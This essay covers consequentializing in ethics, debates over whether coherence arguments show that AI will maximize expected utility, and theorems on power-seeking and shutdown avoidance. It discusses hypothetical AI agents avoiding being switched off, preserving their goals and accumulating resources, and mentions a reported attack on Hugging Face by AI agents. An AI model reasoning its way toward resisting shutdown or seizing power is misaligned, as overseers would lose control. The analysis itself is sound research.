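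Schroeder answers with a theory that Robert Nozick considered, which asks people to maximize the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice one human being for others. Happiness comes in degrees, and people can trade one creature's happiness against another's, while the constraint only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory has a reason to call only happiness good, and to treat goodness as one of two things that make an option worth choosing. Merging the two into a single ranking would hide the difference between them.

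People can also agree on every outcome but disagree about what to do. Frank Jackson imagines that wonderful things will happen if he raises both arms, acceptable things if he raises neither, and dreadful things if he raises only the left. He is free to raise both, but if he raises his left arm, he won't raise his right. Some philosophers think he ought not to raise his left arm, because the outcome would be dreadful. Others think he ought to, because raising it is part of the best thing he can do. If both positions are intelligible, "ought to be done" doesn't just mean "has the best outcome".

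Another objection is that explaining an act's wrongness by its badness gets the order backwards. The philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if breaking promises is bad at all, it is bad because it is wrong. Portmore replies that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring outcomes, so his opponents are the ones who reverse the order.

Paul Hurley takes the objection further in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, arguing that even Aristotelian and Kantian ethics have no real consequentialist counterparts. If the ranking leaves out some of the features that are relevant in these theories, its verdicts differ from theirs. If it includes them all, he argues, the result is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. His claim is stronger than Brown's, because Brown's limits apply only to theories with particular structures.

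### Whether the appeal survives

Sergio Tenenbaum calls Portmore's project "earnest consequentializing". In *The Perils of Earnest Consequentializing* (2014), he grants for the sake of argument that the equivalent theories exist, and asks whether they keep the appeal that led Portmore to construct them. Benjamin Sachs (2010) doubts that they have any advantage. Once a consequentialist has found a ranking on which obeying the rule against lying always brings about the best outcome, a defender of the rule can adopt the same ranking and agree that people may always bring about the best outcome.

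In *Why Consequentialism's "Compelling Idea" Is Not* (2017), Hurley traces the idea's appeal to an ambiguity. Nearly every moral theory accepts that people may always perform the best act, which is hard to deny. The claim that they may always perform the act with the best outcome is distinctively consequentialist, and he finds it much less compelling.

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, grants that this claim can be compelling but argues that consequentializing destroys its appeal. He uses the familiar case of a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Judged only by its effects, pushing is better, because one person dies instead of five. A consequentializer who thinks pushing is wrong must therefore say the killing is bad in itself.

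According to Muñoz, the idea that bringing about the best outcome can't be wrong seems obvious only if acting consists entirely in producing outcomes. If an act can also be a response to something already settled, such as a promise or a right, then the promise or right might make it wrong to pursue the best outcome. He compares acting to believing. If a despot offered you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, you might have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but the fortune wouldn't be evidence for it.

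Muñoz argues that if acting consists entirely in producing outcomes, killing can't be worse than letting die when the effects are the same. In his example, a villain can make people vanish by thought alone. In the first case, the villain makes one person vanish because otherwise five others would. In the second, all six are about to vanish, and he saves the five. Either way, five people survive and one is gone. A consequentializer who thinks only the first case is a wrongful killing must find a difference in the acts themselves, which means giving up the view of action that made consequentialism compelling.

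One reply is that a killing has a different outcome after all, because it produces a killing. Muñoz answers that this assumes the difference it has to explain, since the outcomes differ only if the acts already do. Portmore's view allows a longer explanation, in which the respect you owe your potential victim gives you a reason to prefer not killing him, and that preference makes killing him wrong. Muñoz would count the victim's right as a reason that doesn't depend on outcomes, while Portmore thinks the right can matter by giving you reasons to prefer one outcome to another. The dispute doesn't affect Dreier or Lazar, who don't rely on consequentialism being especially compelling.

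### How finely to tell outcomes apart

Brown's conditions have force only if the same world can appear in different choices. He concedes that agent neutrality would rule out nothing if no two people could ever face the same worlds. Dominance would also lose its force if every world included a record of the options available. No world would then appear in two choices, so a ranking that puts permitted worlds above forbidden ones would fit any theory without dilemmas. (Many rankings would fit, so Brown's demand for exactly one would still not be met.) Recording full histories in the states of an MDP has the same effect.

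Decision theorists face this problem with the axioms of rational preference. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes a man called Maurice who makes three choices:

| Options | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Sightseeing bores him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying home would be cowardly |

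Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences seem to go in a circle, which violates transitivity. But he could say that staying home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome, because only the former is cowardly. Then there is no circle, and his three choices fit utilities of 3 for staying home instead of visiting Rome, 2 for visiting Rome, 1 for mountaineering and 0 for staying home instead of mountaineering.

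But anyone could use this defense. Transitivity applies to choices that share an outcome. If every outcome includes the option the person turned down, "home" in one choice is never the same outcome as "home" in another, and no set of pairwise choices can violate transitivity.

Broome therefore proposes that outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Maurice's circular preferences are consistent if it is rational to care about cowardice. The same preferences would be inconsistent in someone who had no such reason for them. In the two-room example, "in y, having just moved" and "in y, having just stayed" would be different outcomes for a person who walks for exercise, but the same outcome for a person with no reason to care about having moved. If this second person still wanted to be in y whenever she was in x, and in x whenever she was in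 y, her preferences would be inconsistent.

The rule also helps with independence. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney, and a doctor would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Independence implies that the toss is no better than giving the kidney to one of them. This kind of case comes from the economist Peter Diamond. Broome answers that a patient who loses without a fair chance is treated unfairly. Since it is rational to care about unfairness, losing a toss and being passed over are different outcomes under the rule.

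This gives the axioms content again, but they are no longer purely formal, because applying them requires judging which preferences are rational. Followers of David Hume deny that reason can criticize a preference between outcomes unless the preference rests on a mistake or conflicts with other preferences. Broome argues that Humeans can't consistently accept the axioms as requirements of reason and reject every other rational limit on preference, because the axioms require nothing without those other limits.

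Dreier, who is sympathetic to Hume, takes up the problem in *Rational Preference* (1996), which asks whether decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality. If people can distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, the axioms condemn no pattern of choice. Coherence arguments about AI face the same difficulty. A Humean might let people's own concerns determine which outcomes are different, so that Maurice's two ways of staying home differ if he cares about cowardice. But his choices alone can't establish that he cares, because each way of staying home includes a different rejected alternative, and so nobody can offer him a direct choice between them. We would need other evidence, such as what he says or whether he feels ashamed.

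Sen is more willing to include the act of choosing in the outcome. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he distinguishes culmination outcomes, which include only the final result, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include how it came about. A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but not take it unprompted. Someone who prefers mangoes to apples might refuse to take the last mango from a basket, but gladly accept it if another person insisted.

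If we consider only which fruit she gets, the mango lover violates Brown's dominance condition, because she takes the apple when offered one mango and one apple but takes a mango when there is a second one. Sen regards her as a maximizer whose preferences concern comprehensive outcomes, which here need to include only which fruit she gets, whether it is the last of its kind and who chose it. This description can also be tested. If she refused the last mango even when someone else chose it for her, good manners about choosing wouldn't explain her refusal.

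## Coherence arguments and what counts as an outcome

Maurice's circular choices become consistent if each outcome includes the alternative he turned down. The same defense can be made for an AI system whose choices seem circular, and it weakens a well-known argument about AI risk. According to that argument, capable systems will avoid circular choices because they waste resources, so these systems will end up maximizing expected utility, and systems that do so are dangerous.

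The best-known advocate of coherence arguments is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) quotes Yudkowsky's claim that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent".

### Three cents a lap

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay one cent for each trade it likes. It starts with an apple and 100 cents.

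| Trade | Fruit afterward | Cents left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | 100 |
| Apple for cherry | Cherry | 99 |
| Cherry for banana | Banana | 98 |
| Banana for apple | Apple | 97 |

The agent approved of every trade, but it now has the same apple and three cents less. After 33 rounds of this cycle, called a money pump, it has one cent left. An agent that ranks the fruits from best to worst can't be exploited this way, because it stops trading once it has its favorite.

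Circular trading is also a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Here the agent could have kept its apple.

Grace reconstructs the step from coherence arguments like this one to AI roughly as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will, in some situations, choose worse by its own lights than it could have.
2. Advanced AI will tend to avoid such choices, because of how people build it, its own efforts and competition.
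3. So advanced AI will roughly maximize expected utility.
4. Maximizing expected utility is much the same as pursuing a goal.

If the system is very competent and its goal differs from ours, we have a problem.

### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) disputes the fourth step. He argues that every policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function, but some policies are not goal-directed, so maximizing expected utility doesn't imply being goal-directed. The first premise rests on his utility function that gives 1 for each action the policy prescribes. For the second, he describes a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of instructions, one for every history. He uses "goal-directed" intuitively, without defining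 it, but few people would call these three goal-directed. Nobody can exploit them either, since it is hard to see what they want.

Shah's twitching robot could be a random number generator wired to some motors, and it has no goal of twitching. A robot that maximized its lifetime total of twitches might try to secure a power supply and stop people from switching it off. If Shah's robot breaks down and lies still, its behavior still maximizes a utility function, one that favors breaking down at exactly that moment. Nobody can write down that function until the robot has acted, so it doesn't help predict what the robot will do.

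Preferences over histories make the fruit trader's behavior coherent in the same way. Suppose that in each three-step cycle it gets 1 unit of utility for holding a cherry after the first step, 1 for a banana after the second and 1 for an apple after the third, and loses 0.01 for each cent it spends. One lap of trading gives 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, while keeping the apple throughout gives 1, so the trader is paying three cents a lap for something it values. Grace gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If she wanted a trip to Paris, the airline hasn't exploited her.

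The two-room example also contains an even smaller money pump. Suppose the agent always moves and pays a cent for each move. If it cares only about which room it is in, it must prefer y to x and x to y, and it pays to return to where it started. If it values each move at 1, it gains 0.99 per step. The conflict between the two room preferences is the same one that prevented any state-only reward from making constant movement uniquely optimal, and recording the last action in the state removes it here too. So whether an agent is losing money for nothing depends on what we count as an outcome.

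The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't settle what counts as an outcome, because it applies to any set of outcomes. Shah later described it as a way to write down choices compactly. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are transitive, one ranked list of ten covers them all. Adding lotteries creates infinitely many comparisons, and the theorem shows that ten numbers, which can take any values, are still enough if the axioms hold. Shah also considered a world without chance, where the theorem requires little more than transitivity. AI would presumably be just as risky there, and it would be odd if transitivity alone could show that AI is risky.

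Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, since it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from the theorem. He also expects a system that contains an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

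The distinction also affects the common worry that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, and its designer mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst outcome of this error is a stubbed toe. The worry makes more sense for errors about broad goals, such as whether people care that their experiences are real.

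### World states and agents with goals

Some readers replied that Yudkowsky never meant utility to range over histories. His examples concern the state of the world, such as which fruit and how much money an agent has. If utility depends only on that state, Shah's construction doesn't work and circular trading is a mistake again.

One of them suggested a looser rule, under which utility can depend on how long each state lasts, but only in proportion to that time. An agent couldn't then prefer one hour in x to one hour in y and also prefer two hours in y to two hours in x. In the two rooms, this amounts to an undiscounted state-only reward, where each step in a room has a fixed value. The rule therefore excludes some behavior, because an agent that pays to keep moving wouldn't be maximizing any utility function the rule allows.

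Shah accepted that he might be arguing against a claim nobody meant to make. He objected that advocates had presented the conclusion as following from rationality alone, when it also needs an assumption about outcomes that rests on intuition. He also doubted that "world states" would be enough unless they were coarse and recorded only features that humans care about. A full physical description of the two rooms would include the wear on the doorstep and the contents of the agent's memory, so it would work much like a record of the history.

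Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, thought Shah had misread the argument. On her reading, coherence arguments assume that an agent has goals and show that expected utility is the right way to model it. She agreed that they don't show that an agent has goals, and that describing an agent as maximizing expected utility is vacuous without further limits on the utility function.

Shah didn't really dispute this reading. He wrote that the theorem describes how a goal-directed agent should think, and that his post was for readers who had taken a stronger claim from talks and essays. He spelled out the stronger version in a comment on Grace's post: we will build superintelligent agents, they will be rational, so they will maximize expected utility, so they will seek power and kill us. He mentioned a talk that seems to argue this way. The speaker does say that someone has programmed the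 AI with "objects of concern", but it is easy to miss that this is the step that assumes the AI has goals.

Kosoy and Shah disagreed more about whether powerful AI could do without goals. Shah's example was Google Maps, which plans useful routes without trying to acquire anything. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works within a map it was given, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world from experience. She argued that any sufficiently good model would show that resources help with most plans. In her view, having a human carry out the plan wouldn't change much, because a person following a plan they can't understand is an extension of the machine. Their disagreement was about how planning systems work, and neither appealed to a coherence theorem to settle it.

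### Coherence as a force

Grace accepts Shah's logic but thinks the interesting question is how likely different behaviors are, since an argument that rules out no behavior can still show that some are much more likely than others. She also points out that being able to describe an agent's behavior as coherent doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce the behavior.

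In her example, a software assistant is buying its user a gym membership. It offers to pay $5 a week, agrees to upgrade to $7 for extra morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant may prefer that exact sequence of purchases. But if its internal workings favor a membership, a better membership and more money, and weigh these differently from one choice to the next, then it has wasted money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

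She compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. From the street the cars look the same, but the second one will probably drive off eventually.

The pressure could come from the agent itself, from its makers, or from competition with more coherent agents. AI Impacts notes that the agent will change on its own only if it detects the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to bother with it, is able to alter its preferences, and responds to the loss by altering them. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since each trade was an improvement.

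Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to resemble its earlier self. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. A trader could give it a red ball for fifteen blue ones, then take the red ball back for ten. The agent wouldn't object to either trade, but it would lose five blue balls. Grace thinks such an agent is more likely to settle on valuing a red ball at twelve blue ones than to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of red and blue balls. It would then waste less, and so be more effective at pursuing whatever it was already pursuing. She takes this as a reason to expect more goal-directed behavior, though she calls these claims hypotheses and doesn't prove them.

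She also acknowledges limits. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already coherent, so it has no internal pressure to change. An owner who refuses to pay thirteen blue balls for a red one might still push for change if the agent then pays fifteen because it's Tuesday. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, so the force toward coherence can't be overwhelming. It may not act at all on a system that has nothing like preferences.

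She and Shah ended up agreeing about that last case. In the comments, Grace distinguished systems that weakly have goals, because they sometimes favor some outcomes over others, from systems that pursue outcomes consistently. Coherence might push a system from weak goals to strong ones. Shah agreed that this argument makes sense, though neither knew how strong the push is. His objection was to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals. He thought a superintelligent expert system might not care about anything, and he questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, did.

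Part of the disagreement was about wording. The title of Shah's post originally said that coherence arguments do not "imply" goal-directed behavior. Rob Bensinger suggested "entail", because "imply" often means "make likely" in ordinary speech, and the title now uses "entail".

### What it means for a real system to be coherent

Ngo's objection applies to both Shah's opponents and Grace. His 2019 post broadly sides with Shah and argues in part that von Neumann and Morgenstern defined coherence for preferences between lotteries, not for observed behavior. A real trader never faces the same choice twice. If it swaps an apple for a cherry on Monday and ends up with an apple again on Wednesday, someone has to decide whether the two apples are the same outcome. Ngo tried two definitions of coherent behavior, but later added a note that he was no longer confident either was useful, though he stood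 by the post's overall argument.

He made this point against Grace in 2021. She appeals to internal preferences, but she defines a preference as a tendency to favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That definition describes behavior, so Shah's argument applies to it.

Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. They clearly have something to do with real health, but nobody can say how many a person has. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a proof that doctors should triage patients as if everyone had health points would be a great advance, even if it didn't define "damage" or "die". Ngo agreed that it might help with triage, but thought it would be a disaster for someone designing an artificial liver, who needs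 to know about cells and metabolic pathways. He thinks people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities are in the liver designer's position.

Adam Shimi, who also took part, hoped to keep using utility functions, but only ones that make sense given how an agent thinks. Ngo was doubtful, because early AI researchers had spent decades trying to turn internal concepts into mathematics and had largely failed. If Ngo is right, Grace's force may well exist, but we can't yet tell whether it acts on a given system.

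### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The replies so far mostly accept that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will make dominated choices. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied that any theorem shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't show that an agent that violates its axioms will make dominated choices. He made the same complaint about the other commonly cited theorems, including Leonard Savage's.

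Circular preferences do expose an agent to a money pump, so Thornley concentrated on completeness. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to the same apple minus one cent, but has no view on how a banana compares with either. This differs from indifference, because an agent indifferent between the apple and the banana would prefer the banana to the apple minus one cent. A committee that acts only when all its members agree can easily have preferences like this. The agent might swap its apple for a banana, then swap the banana and a cent for an apple, which would leave it with an apple again and one cent less.

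Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the apple for the banana, it refuses to trade the banana for the apple minus a cent. The rule never makes it act against its preferences, because it had no preference between the two. So the agent can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer over these options, but it doesn't lose money for nothing.

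One of Thornley's critics, who had written a book on money pumps, objected that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. By the second trade the original apple is gone, so the agent has no reason to refuse the apple minus a cent. The agent could also have avoided the loss by completing its preferences. Thornley was willing to grant that the agent has no reason to refuse at that point. But the argument about AI is a prediction that advanced agents will have complete preferences because they avoid dominated choices, and an agent can also avoid those choices by remembering what it turned down and refusing anything worse. That seems right, and it shows a gap in the inference, but it leaves open whether anyone would build or train an agent with such a rule.

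Another critic thought the objection was a quibble. He noted that nobody denies there are impossibility theorems about voting just because their assumptions can fail. He found completeness reasonable and asked for an example of a powerful, useful system without it. Thornley answered that people can use the name "coherence theorem" however they like, but the premise in the argument is still false. Others pointed out that an agent might have to think a hundred times as long to fill every gap in its preferences, and that if it filled them carelessly, it could end up with circular preferences. Someone also asked who would run a money pump on a superintelligence. The usual answer is that the system was only predicted to be coherent enough that we can't count on finding a flaw that lets us switch it off.

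Thornley's rule depends on the agent's past choices, so one can still describe the agent as a maximizer by counting the options it turned down as part of the outcome. One commenter thought this missed the point, because the redescription removes the predictions that made the argument interesting. Advocates of coherence arguments expect a capable agent to notice gaps in its preferences and fill them in, but the redescribed agent has no gaps to fill.

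### The 2026 exchange

Yudkowsky commented under Shah's post in 2026, because people were arguing about it on Twitter again. He thought the objection had missed his argument entirely. He wrote that the money pump was the theory, and that in practice almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles. Evolution does the same, he argued, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would "crush out" such preferences. He cited the attack that July on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. He thought agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to succeed.

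The two rooms show what this reply needs. Charge 0.01 for each move, with γ = 0.9, and train the agent on one of two rewards:

| Policy | Return if each step in y earns 1 | Return if each move earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 4.90 | 9.90 |
| Go to y and remain there | 9.50 | 0.50 |

Training on the first reward, which depends on where the agent is, should eliminate constant movement. Training on the second, which depends on the movement itself, should produce an agent that pays a cent per step to go around forever. Training removes arbitrary preferences over histories, provided that satisfying them earns no reward.

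Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made this point by splitting the argument in two. The first part is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason that has to be supplied. The second is that a highly competent agent to which outcomes are what matter will seek power and resources. Shah had shown only that the first part can't be left out, since it's easy to describe desires that an agent could satisfy competently without being frightening, such as a desire to act at random and never plan ahead. Byrnes thought Yudkowsky's remark about training supplied a perfectly good reason, and developers already train systems that way. But it was an additional premise, and he thought Yudkowsky had tended to assume it without argument in his earlier writings.

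Byrnes himself strongly expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but he sees no airtight proof that it will, and he thinks this gap matters for anyone trying to make AI safe. His *Foom & Doom 2* lists "consequentialist preferences" as one of three apparent cruxes between him and Yudkowsky, and gives their disagreements as the reason he is the less pessimistic of the two.

A third participant objected that the term "coherence arguments" had always covered a wide family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's point about training. Byrnes disagreed, calling the claim that developers will keep training AI on long tasks a forecast about developers rather than a coherence argument. He asked readers to imagine a pretend stock market in a classroom where the students don't care about ending up with play money and only want to make the prices spell out funny numbers. Nobody would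 take the obvious chances for profit that appeared everywhere. The other participant replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade coherently.

That reply is correct if some of the players want money, because the market then selects for wealth. In a class where every student prefers funny prices, nobody would take over. The dispute about AI is similar. If developers select systems by what those systems achieve in the world, a system that wastes resources by that standard will tend to lose out, and the coherence argument can apply. The argument therefore depends on the premise that advanced AI will care about later outcomes, described coarsely enough that two different routes can lead to the same one. No theorem about preferences establishes this premise, so the case for it has to come from what developers reward and what their training produces.

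## Whether most rewards favor keeping options open

Folding can turn any single action-dependent reward into a state-only reward on larger states. But in simple models, most state-only rewards give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, while a random utility function on action sequences is as likely to favor shutdown as not.

Many arguments about AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources among these intermediate goals. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and one that wants to make paperclips can both do more toward their goals if they stay switched on.

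### Rearranging the rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this idea into theorems about MDPs with state-only rewards. Rohin Shah, who came up with the twitching robot example, was a coauthor.

Adding a third state, off, to the two rooms shows how the theorems work. From either room, the agent can stay, move to the other room or turn itself off, and once off it stays off. Its best plan is to go straight to the state with the highest reward and remain there. If the three rewards are 3, 1 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to x, y and off. Off gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four.

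Whatever the numbers, if a reward makes off the only best place to end up, swapping the rewards of off and x makes x the only best place. Every arrangement that favors off therefore has its own partner that favors staying on. When Turner and colleagues say that staying on "tends" to be optimal, they mean that for any starting reward, at least as many of its rearrangements favor staying on as favor turning off.

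The swap works because the rooms offer two states the agent can remain in forever, and off offers only one. More generally, suppose the options after one action include a relabeled copy of the options after another, and the agent can't reach either set of options in any other way. The first action then tends to be optimal at every discount factor.

Few realistic environments match up so neatly, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result for agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. Only long-run behavior affects that average, and for any given state, the agent tends not to stay there forever. A robot in a large room, for example, tends not to stay forever on any given spot, though it may pass through it. It can't leave the off state once it enters, so it tends to avoid being switched off at all. In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost ends the game, while surviving leaves thousands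 of long-run possibilities. Most state-only rewards therefore favor avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's score.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the best return available from s, and the average is over possible rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current reward, which the agent can't affect. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and each room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

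Turner and colleagues describe an environment where seeking power is suboptimal for most rewards. This is possible because power is an average over rewards, so large gains under a few rewards can outweigh small losses under many.

### Counting histories

In 2021 Alex Turner, the paper's lead author, worked out how this tendency depends on what a utility function can distinguish. For example, an agent might have four steps and two buttons, A and B. At the first step, A turns the agent off permanently and B leaves it on. At each later step, A takes the agent to x and B takes it to y, but the buttons do nothing if the agent is off. Each thing the utility function can distinguish gets a random value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

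If actions count as part of a history, there are 16 histories, and eight begin with each of the two buttons. Each history is equally likely to be the best, so turning off is best half the time.

If only observations count, the eight histories that begin with A become one, because the agent observes only "off" whichever buttons it presses. The eight that begin with B remain distinct, because the agent visits the rooms in a different order in each. Turning off is then best one time in nine.

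A reward that depends only on the state is even more restrictive. Suppose it assigns fixed values to the states off, x and y, and one of these values is received on each of the last three steps. Moving back and forth between rooms x and y is never better than spending all three steps in the better room, so the best option is whichever of the three states has the highest value, which is off one time in three.

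| What gets its own value | Values if off | Values if on | Turning off is best | With 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each history of actions and observations | 8 | 8 | 1 time in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Each history of observations | 1 | 8 | 1 time in 9 | 1 in 524,289 |
| Each state | 1 | 2 | 1 time in 3 | 1 in 3 |

For any utility function on the 16 histories, swapping the values it assigns to the two sets of eight histories reverses the preference between the buttons, so exactly as many rearrangements favor A as favor B. The result in the first row therefore doesn't depend on random sampling.

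One reader compared Turner's result to an experiment with a chess program that assigned random values to positions. Versions that searched more deeply consistently beat versions that searched less deeply. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain an extreme value, so the deeper-searching versions favored moves that gave them more legal moves later, which is an advantage in chess.

Folding actions into states can remove the tendency to stay on. Suppose the state also records the last button the agent pressed. x and y don't split, because A always leads to x and B to y, but off splits into "off, after A" and "off, after B". With two on states and two off states, a random state-only reward favors turning off half the time. Folding is harmless when a designer has a particular reward in mind, because she can give both versions of off the same value, but a random reward usually gives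 them different values.

In the model, the agent still chooses an action at each step after it turns off, which may seem odd because the action has no effect. If it had no more choices after turning off, only one history would begin with A, and turning off would be best one time in nine even if actions counted. So the result also depends on how the designer models shutdown.

Turner applied these counts to the dispute over coherence. Preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms correspond to utility functions, so the same proportions hold for both. If an agent's preferences concern states or observations, learning that they are coherent is some evidence that it will try to avoid being shut down and keep its options open, but if they concern histories of actions, it is no evidence of what the agent will do.

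Real agents with action-dependent rewards may still prefer to avoid shutdown. Designers rarely want to give each sequence of button presses its own random value. The cleaning robot that loses a point for shoving a chair can still earn more by staying on and cleaning.

### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would be likely to do if its desires were random. He gives a random value to every complete way the world could turn out, counting the agent's own choice as part of the outcome. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is to acquire resources or protect its own life.

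With three or more acts, there is a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose A and B each lead to a known outcome, while C leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability. If the outcomes' values are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, C's expected value is an average of four draws, so its standard deviation is half that of A's or B's value. C is therefore the best of the three only about 28% of the time, compared with 36% each for A and B, and it is also less likely to be the worst. It's hard to see how this bias would favor resources or better technology, whose effects are often unpredictable.

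Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping choices open. Suppose an agent sees one prize a day for five days, and taking a prize ends the game. If every outcome has an independent random value, taking the first prize is best only one time in five. Gallow's outcomes include the agent's actions, but the bias remains because the agent has no more choices after it takes a prize. This is like the version of the off switch in which the agent stops pressing buttons.

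The same arithmetic gives an agent a reason to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. There are three possible outcomes, and two of them involve keeping its desires. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the best outcome is one of those two with probability 2/3.

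But an agent biased toward having more choices may still risk its survival. In Gallow's example, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With up to ten rounds, ten of the eleven possible plans begin with playing, so if every plan were equally likely, the agent would probably play. Gallow adds that eliminating humanity might leave an agent with fewer choices, because other people create many of the decisions one has to make.

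Random desires produce some convergence, but Gallow thinks this gives only weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence. His results also show that the convergence depends heavily on the decision the agent faces. With most random desires, an agent would rather avoid an off switch that leaves it with nothing to do, or a safe option that ends the game.

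### Which rewards are likely

Turner and colleagues count all rearrangements of a reward's values among states equally, although some may be more likely than others. They acknowledge that designers don't choose a reward by shuffling values and usually try to specify a good one. A different weighting, such as one that favors simpler rewards, could give different proportions.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, supports this objection with a thought experiment that replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. The only activity there is internal and harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the agent's only other options are x and y, a random state-only reward favors Dreamland 98 times in 100.

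Thorstad thinks this creates a dilemma. If the theorem predicts what agents will do, then designers can make them harmless by offering them a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would realize that different ways of counting sheep are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior, and it's no longer clear why having only one off state should count against shutdown.

One possible answer, adapted from Broome's rule for outcomes, is to count two states separately only if the agent might plausibly care about the difference. Rooms in which the agent can do different kinds of work might then count separately, while 98 ways of counting sheep would count as one. This seems reasonable, but it requires judging what the agent is likely to value, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed not to require that.

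Thorstad also argues that an agent's behavior depends on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. An agent with a reward of 3 for off, 1 for x and 0 for y will turn itself off, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would make it stay on. The number of rearrangements that favor staying on matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In 18 of the 24 rearrangements, one of the crimes has the highest value, but this doesn't mean the person had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal.

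This is a good objection to reading the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training will reliably produce the intended values, which people who worry about AI doubt. Thorstad is more optimistic about this, partly because language models already show a good understanding of morality.

An agent that values power may still reject some ways of getting it. Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents wanting power enough to permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents which care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also write that they don't yet understand when seeking power, in their sense, takes power away from anyone else.

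### From optimal agents to trained ones

The original theorems cover only optimal policies, but trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, a decision-making process is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward, can redirect it toward different results.

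For example, suppose a badly trained agent reaches the state with the highest reward only 70% of the time. If swapping the rewards of off and x also swaps how often the agent ends up in each, the earlier pairing argument still works. It fails for an agent that turns itself off whatever the reward is, because swapping the rewards doesn't change where that agent ends up. Turner and Tadepalli show that many ways of making decisions are retargetable in this sense, and they apply their results to agents that learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

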